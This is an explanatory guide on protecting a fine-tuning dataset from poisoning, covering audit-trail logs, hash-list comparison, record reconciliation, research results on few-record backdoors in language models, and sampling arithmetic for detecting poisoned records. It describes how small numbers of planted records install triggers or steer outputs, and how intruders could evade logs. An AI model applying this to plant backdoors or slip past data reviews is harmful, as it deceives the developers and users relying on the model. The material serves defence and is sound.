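If one of the three remaining support agents had planted the answers, the access list would not have stopped them. It would have made the change traceable, because each editor now has a personal account and a log can link the edit to that account. This may deter an employee who expects someone to check the log, but it works less well against an intruder with a stolen password.

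The fifty answers arrived in the contractor's batch, but the company's records connect them to the data engineer who imported it, and she did nothing wrong. The company can trace the delivery to the contractor, but only the contractor can find out which of its five writers was responsible, and only if it kept its own list. The new delivery folder lets the approver stop the batch before it enters the dataset, but this depends on the approver recognising a bad answer among the good ones.

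## Modification logs and their review before a training run

A modification log records every change to a dataset, including who made it, when, what changed and why. The access list allowed the contractor's batch, but a log would at least show that it was added. Before a training run, someone compares the log with the data.

Drug manufacturers have kept logs of this kind, which they call audit trails, for decades. Inspectors check them because an altered test result can put a bad medicine on sale. The drug rules don't apply to an electronics retailer, but they set out in detail what a log should contain, and inspectors have learned how people avoid being logged.

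### What an entry contains

When a support agent corrects one answer, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | Support agent 3, own account |
| Time | 12 March, 14:05 UTC |
| Record | No. 18,204 |
| Old content | "You can return the product within 14 days." |
| New content | "You can return the product within 30 days." |
| Reason | Returns policy changed on 10 March |
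| Approver | Support manager, 13 March |

People often leave the old content out of a modification log. Without it, a reviewer can't tell what the agent changed, and nobody can undo a bad edit. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, in the US federal regulations, requires that changes to an electronic document not obscure the earlier content. If the training records are long, the log can hold a hash of each version instead, provided the company keeps the old versions somewhere.

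In a draft of new European rules on computer systems, PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, says the log should also include the time zone and, for people with several roles, the role they were acting in. When someone changes a value, the system should ask for the reason. The wording may still change. The draft came out in July 2025, according to ECA Academy's *Annex 11 Draft*. GMP Publishing reports that the drafting group has since sorted about 2,900 comments, and it reproduces a timetable that puts the revision in the last quarter of 2026.

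Under the PIC/S draft, systems should log what users do by hand. A training-data log must also record what programs do, because the company's import script automatically adds chats overnight. For a script or an AI agent, the entry should give the account it ran under and the person responsible for it.

PIC/S doesn't include the approver in its list of details, since drug companies record approval separately, as a signature. A small team can record the approver in the last column, which the approver should fill in from their own account.

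### What makes a log evidence

A log is evidence only if it is complete. For older equipment with no automatic audit trail, *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the UK medicines regulator MHRA, accepts logbooks and a written procedure, as long as the company can prove that they work. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US drug regulator FDA's guidance on good manufacturing practice, describes another manual method, in which a company can issue numbered forms and count them back in.

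A complete log also records what happens to whole files. The FDA includes attempts to rename or delete a file in its list of what an audit trail can track. Someone who replaces the master file with another of the same name may have changed all 50,000 records, and a log of edits made inside the file would not show the replacement.

People also have to log each change when they make it. The FDA doesn't accept notes on loose paper that staff throw away after copying them into the official notebook. A support agent who fills in the whole week's log on Friday will forget some corrections and guess the reasons for others. Anyone who can set the system clock back can make a late change look as if it came before the review, so PIC/S wants any change to the system time to create its own entry.

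The third condition is that the people whose changes appear in the log can't edit it. Under the PIC/S draft, no user could edit an audit trail or switch it off. Only an administrator not involved in the manufacturing work could change its settings, and the trail would record that change.

### What reviewers check in drug manufacturing

The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to reading the crossed-out entries on a paper form, so whoever reviews the final figures should look at the earlier ones at the same time. Before a company releases a batch of medicine, its quality unit must review and approve all the production documents, including their audit trails. PIC/S also wants companies to review the audit trail before release, unless they can justify the risk of finding an unwarranted change later.

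For a training dataset, the natural equivalent of a batch release is the start of the training run.

The PIC/S draft states that reviewing every entry may not be effective and calls for reviews that concentrate on the riskiest changes. It describes checking the reason for a change as a key part of the review. The reviewer should be someone who wasn't directly involved in the work.

MHRA also allows "exception reporting", a tested search for entries the company has defined in advance as abnormal. The electronics company could search for changes without an approver, changes made at night, and any account that altered more than a hundred answers in a day. A spreadsheet filter can find these, but it won't flag an attacker who alters ten answers every afternoon.

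As evidence of the review, MHRA asks for a date, a signature and an explicit statement of whether the reviewer found problems. An empty "issues" box could mean that the reviewer found none or that nobody looked.

Inspectors have found companies breaking these rules in fairly crude ways. Alston & Bird (2018), a law firm, reviewed the conduct described in FDA warning letters since 2014. Companies had switched off audit trails and thrown away test results. People had signed batch documents for reviews they hadn't carried out, and some documents described work that never took place. The FDA says such violations have led to warning letters, import alerts and consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements.

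Other companies keep a log but misunderstand what it is for. Buta writes in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail* that many teams think they meet the US rule by logging who changed what and when, although the rule has been in force since 1997. Inspectors who look further soon find gaps. Neither Buta nor the law firm gives a rate, so it is hard to say how common these failures are.

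For a small AI team, the signature without a review is probably the likeliest of them, especially just before a launch.

The FDA also prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired result. A dataset reviewer would be doing the same if they found a suspicious answer in one sample, drew another and filed only the second.

Bad edits are harder to spot in a log of changes to support answers than in a log of changes to medical laboratory measurements. Nobody should normally need to alter a measurement, so any alteration is suspicious. Support answers are supposed to change when the returns policy does, so fifty bad edits don't stand out among a thousand good ones.

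### The review, step by step

The procedure for the electronics company has six steps.

1. **Freeze the data.** An engineer copies the dataset to a folder that nobody can write to, including the import script. Staff can go on correcting answers in the working file, but those corrections wait for the next version. Clinical trials do something similar. MHRA describes how a company "locks" trial data by removing editing rights once the data work is complete.

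2. **Compare the frozen copy with the approved version.** A simple program lists each record that somebody has added, deleted or altered. The reviewer starts from this list because the log contains only the changes that people or programs logged.

3. **Reconcile the differences with the log.** Every difference needs an entry, and every entry needs a difference. An entry without one also deserves a question. Perhaps someone reversed the change, or perhaps the engineer froze the wrong file.

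4. **Question the weak entries.** The reviewer asks about each change that has no reason or no approver. "Update" and "fix" don't count as reasons. It also helps to pick a few entries that look perfectly good and ask the people named in them whether they made those changes. This can expose a stolen password.

5. **Sign off or stop the run.** If a difference remains unexplained, the run doesn't start. The company can restore the affected records from the approved version, but that is a change too, so it needs a log entry and a new frozen copy. It should keep the records it removed. The FDA requires the same of drug companies, which must keep an invalid test result on file with the investigation that justified excluding it.

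6. **Train on exactly the frozen copy.** The engineer checks its hash on the training server just before the run. Afterwards the company stores the copy, which becomes the approved version for the next review. Booth and colleagues note that being able to go back to the data can help identify the root cause of a vulnerability that turns up later.

### Reconciling the counts

Suppose the version the company last approved had 49,250 records. Since then, the contractor has delivered 600 new records, the script has imported 300 chats, and staff have deleted 150 duplicates. Staff have also corrected 1,100 answers, which doesn't affect the count.

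Opening count + additions − deletions = closing count

49,250 + 900 − 150 = 50,000

The frozen copy has 50,000 records, so the counts agree. The 900 additions and 1,100 corrections also account for the 2,000 changed records in the dataset.

If the copy had 50,020 records, the reviewer would have to explain the extra twenty. The script might have run once more before the freeze, or somebody might have logged twenty deletions without making them. The sum can't show which happened, but it takes a minute and needs no special software.

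Errors can also cancel out. If one person adds twenty records and another deletes twenty, and neither logs the change, the total is still correct.

An attacker can easily exploit the same weakness. Suppose the contractor's batch is clean, but an intruder uses a support agent's password to open the dataset and overwrites fifty old answers about cracked screens with answers that recommend the repair shop. The intruder doesn't record the change in the spreadsheet the company uses as its log. The dataset still has 50,000 records, so counting them won't reveal the change, and the reviewer has to compare the content.

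### Comparing content with a list of hashes

A single hash of the whole file is little help at this point, because the 2,150 legitimate changes alter it anyway.

A hash list gives each record's number and a separate code for that record. The company makes one list when it approves a version and another when it freezes the next. A program then compares the two lists by record number. If a number appears only in the new list, the record was added, and if it appears only in the old list, the record was deleted. If a number appears in both lists with different codes, somebody has altered the record.

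After the intruder's attack, the comparison gives these results:

| Records | Expected from the log | Found in the hash lists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| Deleted | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Altered | 1,100 | 1,150 | +50 |
| Unchanged | 48,000 | 47,950 | −50 |

Even if nobody suspects the repair shop beforehand, the program can print the numbers of the fifty unexplained records, and the reviewer can read all of those records in under an hour.

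The reviewer shouldn't rely on these totals alone. If the intruder had overwritten fifty answers that staff had already corrected, the number of altered records would have stayed at 1,100. The program should also check that each altered record still matches the new content in its latest log entry.

Hashing the records takes little storage or time. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 64 characters long, so the list for 50,000 records takes up about three megabytes, and an ordinary laptop can compute it in seconds. OWASP considers it very important to verify dataset entries by hash.

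Formatting changes can cause false alarms. If a program saves the dataset with a different kind of line break, every code may change and the comparison may report 50,000 altered records. The engineer can prevent this by converting the text to one standard form before computing the codes, but the conversion shouldn't discard much. If it ignores invisible characters, for example, an attacker could add them as a trigger without changing the codes.

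People who can edit the data also must not be able to change the old list, or they could replace its codes along with the records. One solution is to hash the list itself, which produces a single code that fits on the page the approver signs. PIC/S suggests printing a hash on the signature page when someone signs an electronic document in ink, so that a later change to the document invalidates the signature.

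### Hard cases

Suppose a data engineer imports a contractor's batch and the log records it as a single entry, "600 records, contractor delivery". The entry is accurate, and it shows the reviewer that the batch exists and who imported it. But it doesn't show who wrote each answer, and if somebody added ten extra records and changed the figure to 610, the entry would look just as plausible.

MHRA advises against combining several operations into one transaction, because the audit trail then records them only when the user saves. For an import, it is practical to attach a list of each record's number, hash and writer, and to require the writers' names in the contract. The NSA also recommends digitally signing a dataset when it arrives, which makes it possible to check later whether an answer was in the original delivery or was added afterwards.

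An administrator who can edit the log can hide changes to the data. If one of the two administrators of the shared drive alters fifty answers and adds fifty matching log entries under a support agent's name, the reconciliation will balance. The reviewer can't detect this from the log alone, but might discover it by asking the agent about those entries. The FDA recommends giving administrator rights to people who aren't responsible for the content. They have less motive to alter it, though they still can.

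A company can make later alterations visible by chaining the entries. A program computes a code for each new entry from its text and the code of the entry before:

code 412 = hash(entry 412 + code 411)

If someone changes entry 300, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. An administrator could recompute the whole chain, so the latest code has to go to someone the administrators don't control, such as an outside accountant who receives it by email every Friday. Checking the log against the accountant's copy then reveals any change to entries from before that Friday, but not an entry that was false from the start.

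Even a well-meant change between review and training can lead a model to learn from unreviewed data. For example, an approver signs off on the data on Thursday. On Friday an engineer corrects a misspelt product name in the working file and starts the run from that file. The model then learns from the correction and everything else that reached the working file after the freeze, none of which anyone reviewed.

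An automatic log will record these late changes, but nobody is due to read them until the next review. The hash check on the training server reveals the problem in time, because the working file's hash won't match the one on the signed page. MHRA suggests that periodic audits check whether anyone has requested changes to data after its review, which is useful for companies that don't have a hash check.

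The data can also change after the hash check. A training program may shorten long answers, remove duplicates or mix in a second dataset as it loads the file. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking versions of the tools that prepare the data and documenting the whole training process. The electronics company can freeze its preparation script together with the dataset and put both hashes on the signed page. If it trains through a supplier's online service, it can check the file it uploads but has to trust the supplier after that.

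If the fifty poisoned answers had come in an earlier delivery and been included in the first approved version, the hash lists would match, the log would have no new entries for them, and the data would pass review. It would pass every later review too, since each one starts from a version that already contains the poison.

A company building its first dataset has no earlier version to compare it with, so every record is an addition and the log can only show where each one came from. Booth and colleagues recommend noting which data has no known origin, and the first reviewer can at least start with that data.

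A properly approved change can still have harmful content, which is how the fifty records got in. The engineer logged the import the same day, the attached list accounts for all 600 records, the reason is "new answers from contractor", and the approver's name is in the last column. The log can't reveal the poison, because everyone at the company followed the procedure. MHRA acknowledges the same limit in its own field, where controls that protect data integrity don't necessarily guarantee the data's quality.

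A more specific reason in the log would help a little. If the company had ordered answers about returns and battery life, a reviewer could tell from the customers' questions alone that fifty answers about cracked screens didn't belong. If the order included screen repairs, somebody would have to read the answers to notice that they keep recommending the same shop.

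## How few poisoned records an attack needs

The access list and the log didn't stop the fifty repair-shop answers, so the company can now find them before training only by reading the records. Its reviewer has time to read a few hundred. Whether that is enough depends on how many poisoned records an attacker needs to add.

### Number and share

People measure the size of a poisoning attack by the number of poisoned records in the dataset or by their share of the dataset. At the electronics company, the number is 50 and the share is 0.1%.

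As datasets grow, it matters more whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of records. If an attack works only when 1% of the data is poisoned, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned records for a dataset ten times as large. If fifty records are enough at any size, the attacker still needs only fifty, and the poisoned share of the larger dataset is a tenth of what it was in the smaller one.

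A reviewer who picks records at random comes across poison in proportion to its share. This table gives the average number of poisoned records in a sample of 200:

| Records in the dataset | Poisoned, if the attack needs 1% | Average in the sample | Poisoned, if the attack needs 50 | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 2 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 50 | 0.02 |

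Reading 200 records works as well on a huge dataset as on a small one if an attack needs a fixed share of the records to be poisoned. But if it needs a fixed number, the same sample becomes less likely to contain a poisoned record as the dataset grows. With 50 poisoned records, for example, a reviewer who wants an average of two in the sample would have to read 2,000 records out of 50,000, or 20,000 out of 500,000.

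Earlier studies of pre-training mostly assumed that an attack's success depended on the percentage of the training data that was poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite one in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For their own largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

### 250 documents in pre-training

To test the assumption, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. That gave 24 combinations, and they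 ran each three times.

The poisoned documents carried the gibberish backdoor. To test whether a model had learned it, the researchers had the model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and it is very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

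With 250 documents, models of every size learned the backdoor, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, none did. The share that 250 documents made up differed greatly between the models:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
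| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. With 250 poisoned documents, the effect was actually weakest in the smallest model, according to the charts published with the summary by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study.

The same charts suggest that 100 documents isn't a safe number. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models showed almost no effect until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then the effect rose steeply. The runs with 100 documents may have ended just before that point, and the study included no runs with 150.

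Souly and colleagues found a similar result in experiments that took less compute. They resumed pre-training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved intermediate versions, using the backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model had been trained on so far. It made little difference whether the model had already completed a quarter of its original training or nearly all of it. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a backdoored Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean version.

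These attacks only made models produce gibberish or switch languages, which are simple behaviours that do little harm by themselves. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to backdoor the way a model writes code or to get around its safety training, and says it is unclear how far the trend continues in larger models. The 520-billion-parameter model mentioned at the start would be forty times the size of the largest one in the study.

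Anthropic also argues that the findings help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main difficulty is getting any records into the dataset. That argument is reasonable for the open web but less reassuring for a company that buys answers from a contractor, because adding records to the dataset is the job of the contractor's writers.

### Fine-tuning with more and more clean data

The electronics company fine-tunes an existing model, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to its situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records and repeated each experiment five times. The result again depended largely on the number of poisoned records, and the models still refused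 harmful requests without the trigger.

They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. In one set of experiments, they used poisoned records to train it to answer in German after a trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned records. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. They ran most of the experiments on the largest dataset only once because of the cost, so the exact range is uncertain.

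The researchers also looked for a formula that fits the results. For the Llama model they arrived at

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

where n is the number of records in the dataset and p is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, going from 1,000 records to 100,000 adds only three or four to the number of poisoned records an attacker needs. They warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so it shouldn't be used to predict the outcome of a particular attack. But it does show how weak the influence of dataset size was in these experiments.

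The number needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. In a dataset of 1,000 records, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 20 poisoned records to pass 80% at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, and about 90 at the lowest. A lower rate therefore makes an attack harder, though 90 records is still not many.

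Fifty poisoned records out of 50,000 is close to what worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, both in number and in share. The comparison is limited because every attack in the study used a trigger, and the repair-shop answers have none.

### Ten records in a thousand

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack more like the repair-shop one. Without using a trigger, they tried to make a model mention a chosen thing, such as a particular country or year, whenever it did one kind of task, and behave normally on everything else. The main task was writing a poem to a given title.

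Researchers mixed 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 benign ones and fine-tuned 12 open models on the mixture. The models came from five families and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they tried 16 versions of the attack and counted how many poems contained the planted content.

| Result on the poem task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average over all models and versions | 38.8% |
| Best version, most vulnerable model (Qwen-3-8B) | 91.5% |
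| Best version, most resistant model (Mistral-7B) | 57.1% |

The best version succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12 models. The researchers report this figure first, but it assumes the attacker happens to choose the best version for the model. The average better indicates what an attacker could expect without testing. On two other writing tasks, the average success rate was lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%.

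In the version of the attack used to compare output lengths, it succeeded in 33.7% of cases when the output was about 100 words long and in 11.4% when it was about 1,000. Answers from a customer-support model are usually short, so the electronics company is at greater risk than if its model wrote long answers.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave the poisoned models 500 prompts from 50 unrelated tasks and checked whether the planted content appeared. It appeared in 0.47% of answers on average. Two models averaged more than 1.3%, and the worst combination of model and version reached 6.6%. Scores on three general tests moved by about one percentage point.

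A later paper, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), found that planted content sometimes leaks heavily into other tasks. It describes 108 poisoned models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples added to 1,000 benign ones. Twenty-three of the models also produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on some other task. This is compatible with the earlier average, because a model can be clean on dozens of tasks and badly affected on one that resembles the target. At the electronics company, the repair shop might also appear in answers about broken hinges, which would give a tester a second chance to notice it.

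The two papers also differ on whether the method of fine-tuning can protect a model. Many teams use LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In *PoisonForge*, the attack succeeded in 43.1% of cases with LoRA but in only 4.7% when the researchers adjusted all the parameters. In the later paper, 16 of 72 models trained by adjusting all the parameters reached a success rate of at least 60%, all of them at the higher learning rate, so the low figure in *PoisonForge* seems to have depended on the settings.

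### What ten in a thousand leaves open

Sun, Suri and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the dataset. Ten poisoned examples among 1,010 are also about 1% of the data. In a dataset of 50,000 records, matching that number would take 10 poisoned records, while matching that share would take about 500. The electronics company's fifty fall between the two, and we can't tell from the benchmark whether they would be enough.

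Another difference may help the company. The benign examples in *PoisonForge* came from other tasks, so the models saw no clean poems. The company's dataset probably contains many honest answers about cracked screens, which teach the model to answer such questions without naming the shop. These would probably weaken the attack. Its success may then depend on the share of poison among the answers about cracked screens, which is much higher than 0.1%. If the dataset has 200 honest answers on the subject, the fifty poisoned ones make up a fifth of all the answers about cracked screens.

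Across the benchmark's models, which ranged from 2 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers found no consistent relation between size and vulnerability. The largest model in the pre-training study had only 13 billion parameters, but the benchmark tested only fine-tuning.

### Whether clean data dilutes poison

In May 2025, five months before Souly and colleagues published their results, the NSA and its partner agencies recommended adding clean training data as a defence, "provided that these poisoned examples are small in number". The added data is meant to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. One method the agencies mention is data augmentation, in which a team creates slightly altered copies of its existing records.

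In the fine-tuning experiments, a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened the backdoors, so the advice may not work against the fifty repair-shop answers, even though they are few.

The advice works better for indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

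damage ≈ C × share^a

C and a are constants that the researchers fitted to the results, and both changed with the model's size and the stage of training. The researchers prove that a would normally be 2 under simple mathematical assumptions, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The values for their real models were not whole numbers, but adding clean data reduces the damage whenever a is positive. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and didn't measure whether any backdoor worked.

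Dilution should also help against some targeted attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes one whose success depends on the share of poisoned records in the training data, not their number.

In other cases, adding clean data makes poisoned records more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues show this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with a small program that recognises handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of other digits. When they tested it on pictures of those other digits with a patch added, it called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

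Their explanation is that at first either the digit or the patch could account for the label "7", because the two always appear together. The program then learns from the clean pictures that the digits 0 to 4 normally have other labels, which leaves the patch as the only good explanation and so identifies it as the trigger.

The researchers found the same effect in language models. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect on their own, but when the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the backdoor appeared in 72% of answers to prompts containing the trigger. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone didn't produce it. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor without removing it.

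This makes it risky to test a suspicious delivery by training a model on that delivery alone. That model might behave perfectly, while a model trained on the full dataset, including the same records, picks up a backdoor. But the effect depended on a trigger, and most of the experiments needed hundreds or thousands of poisoned examples to produce it. It is unclear whether fifty answers without a trigger would have the same effect.

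Data augmentation has a more basic problem. A company that doesn't know which records are poisoned will make altered copies of those too. If it makes one copy of each of its 50,000 records, it has 100 poisoned records instead of 50, and their share is still 0.1%.

### Training on clean data afterwards

Training on clean data after the poisoned records weakens a backdoor more than mixing the two, though not reliably. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly and was still partly there at the end. In fine-tuning, they put all the poisoned records first, and the backdoor had almost disappeared after the Llama model had trained on 100,000 clean records.

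The researchers could remove a backdoor faster by training against it. About a hundred German questions with English answers were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on Pythia. But they knew which behaviour to correct. The electronics company doesn't know about the repair shop, and if it did, it could delete the fifty answers instead.

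Other attacks remain almost as effective after later training. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack succeeded in 81% of cases, and in 80% after further fine-tuning on clean data.

The company normally shuffles its records before training, so no long stretch of clean data follows the poison. It could instead add 50,000 clean answers to the mixture, which would halve the share of poison to 0.05%. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share, it would work about as well as before. The reviewer's sample of 200 would contain 0.1 poisoned records on average, down from 0.2.

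## Random sampling: the chance of drawing a poisoned record

With an average of 0.2 poisoned records in a sample of 200, most samples contain none, some contain one, and a few contain two or more. The reviewer draws only one sample before a training run, so the company needs to know the chance that it contains at least one poisoned record. With fifty poisoned records in the dataset, that chance is about 18%.

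### Frame, sample and draw probability

The sampling frame is the set of records from which the reviewer draws the sample. At the electronics company, it is the frozen copy of the dataset, which holds all 50,000 records. *Standard Guide for Sampling Design*, from the standards body ASTM, describes a frame as a numbered list and notes that the frame sometimes covers a different population from the one the user wanted. If the reviewer works from a spreadsheet that leaves out the contractor's latest delivery, the chance of drawing one of the fifty repair-shop answers is zero, no matter how many records they read.

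Deleted records are missing from every sampling frame. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, notes that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. Similarly, no sample of the training data will reveal that somebody removed the answers about a faulty battery. The company has to compare the hash lists to find that out.

In a random sample of 200, every possible set of 200 records is equally likely to be drawn. The draw probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned record.

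We assume for now that the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they read. This sets aside what auditors call nonsampling risk, which is the risk of mistakes, such as overlooking an error on the page, that can happen even when somebody reads everything.

### The formula

Let N be the number of records in the frame, k the number of poisoned records and n the number the reviewer reads. The easiest way to find the chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is to calculate the chance of drawing none and subtract it from 1.

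On the first draw, 49,950 of the 50,000 records are clean. If the reviewer draws a clean one, 49,949 of the remaining 49,999 are clean, and so on for 200 draws:

chance of missing = 49,950/50,000 × 49,949/49,999 × … × 49,751/49,801

The general version counts samples instead of draws. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b records out of a, then C(N, n) samples are possible, and C(N − k, n) of them contain only clean records. So

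draw probability = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. For the company it comes to 18.2%.

Multiplying 200 fractions is tedious. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest looked for formulas that election officials could use with a pocket calculator. They found them by swapping the roles of the two groups, considering whether each poisoned record ends up in the sample instead of whether each record in the sample is poisoned.

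The company's reviewer leaves 49,800 records unread. The first poisoned record is among them with a chance of 49,800/50,000, or 0.996. For the second the chance is 49,799/49,999, which is almost the same. Using 0.996 for all fifty gives

draw probability ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k = 1 − 0.996^50 ≈ 18%

Aslam and colleagues prove that this approximation never overstates the chance of detection. In the company's case, it understates the chance by about 0.01 percentage points.

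The position of the poisoned records doesn't affect the chance of drawing one. A random sample is as likely to include one of fifty consecutive poisoned answers as one of fifty scattered through the file.

### How much the reviewer has to read

Aslam and colleagues also turned the calculation round, to find how many items an auditor has to check for a given level of confidence. For 95% their formula is

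n ≈ (N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

They prove that at this level it never gives too small a sample and never exceeds the smallest sufficient one by more than three. For the company's dataset it gives these results:

| Poisoned records | Draw probability with 200 read | Records to read for 95% | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87% | 300 | 5 |
| 50 | 18% | 2,900 | 48 |
| 10 | 4% | 12,900 | 215 |
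| 1 | 0.4% | 47,500 | 792 |

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned record, a reviewer would need a little over a working week if the dataset contained fifty, more than five weeks if it contained ten, and nearly five months if it contained only one. In that last case, the reviewer has to read 95% of the dataset, no matter how they choose the sample. Aslam and colleagues say that finding out whether any fraud occurred would mean testing everything.

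Each additional record read also adds less to the chance of finding a poisoned one. With fifty poisoned records, reading 400 records gives a 33% chance of drawing at least one, reading 1,000 gives 64%, and reading 2,000 gives 87%. Going from 87% to 95% requires reading another 900.

A rule such as "read 1% of the data" has no good justification. Some US states use a fixed percentage for their election audits, and Aslam and colleagues show that a 1% sample gives 95% confidence only if there are about 300 or more bad items. For the company, a 1% sample is 500 records and would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one of the fifty poisoned records.

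The chance of drawing a poisoned record grows over several training runs if the poison stays in the dataset and the reviewer draws a new sample each time. After five reviews of 200 records, it is about 63%. But if the first poisoned record turns up in the fifth review, the company has already trained four models on the poisoned dataset.

### What a clean sample shows

If the dataset contains fifty poisoned records, a random sample of 200 records has an 82% chance of including none of them. The reviewer will usually find nothing, and the company has to decide how far to trust a clean result.

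By the rule of three, if a random sample of n records contains none that are poisoned, the poisoned share of the dataset is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If a share f of the dataset is poisoned, that chance is roughly (1 − f)^n. It drops to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

The numerator is −2.9957, or nearly −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when the share f is small, so n ≈ 3/f and f ≈ 3/n. This means a sample large enough to contain three poisoned records on average will contain at least one about 95% of the time.

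A clean sample of 300 gives a limit of 1%, or 500 of the 50,000 records. The company's sample of 200 gives a limit of 1.5%, or 750 records, which is fifteen times the number in the contractor's batch.

The 95% means that if the dataset contained 500 or more poisoned records, a sample of 300 would come out clean at most about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the dataset contains fewer than 500. That probability also depends on how likely an attack was in the first place, which can't be determined from the sample alone. The 500 is also not an estimate of the number of poisoned records, since a dataset with none would produce the same clean sample.

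The rule can be used to compare two companies that both say they inspected their data by hand. If each has 50,000 records and found no poison in its sample, the one that read 20 records can rule out only that about 7,000 or more are poisoned. (This figure comes from the exact calculation, because the rule of three is rough for samples this small.) The one that read 2,000 can rule out that about 75 or more are poisoned. A customer who asks how many records a supplier read, and how it picked them, can work out the limit without seeing any of the data.

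Auditors and medical researchers use the same arithmetic. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who tolerates a 5% failure rate checks 60 items, finds no failures and may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. This matches the rule, since 3/60 is 5%. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero cases don't prove the drug is harmless, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. The same questions about sample size and thoroughness apply when a manual check finds no poisoned records.

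### The same calculation for pre-training data

The chance of drawing a poisoned record is much lower in a copy of the web. The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 documents was trained on 260 billion tokens. To calculate the chance, we also need the number of documents. The researchers give an average length only for the poisoned documents, which is 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones have the same average length, the training data contains about 155 million documents.

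A reviewer who reads 10,000 of them has this chance of drawing one of the 250:

1 − (1 − 10,000/155,000,000)^250 ≈ 1.6%

The assumed document length doesn't matter much. If the average document is half as long, there are twice as many documents and the chance falls to 0.8%. If it is three times as long, the chance rises to 4.7%.

A document of 1,680 tokens takes about five minutes to read, so one person would need about five months to read 10,000 of them. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned document, the reviewer would have to read about 1.8 million, which would take more than seventy years.

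Reading only the opening of each document would save time but could miss the poison. In the study, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and the gibberish.

If all 10,000 sampled documents were clean, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of poisoned documents at 0.03%. In a corpus of 155 million documents, that is about 46,000, more than 180 times as many as the attack needed.

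### Drawing the sample

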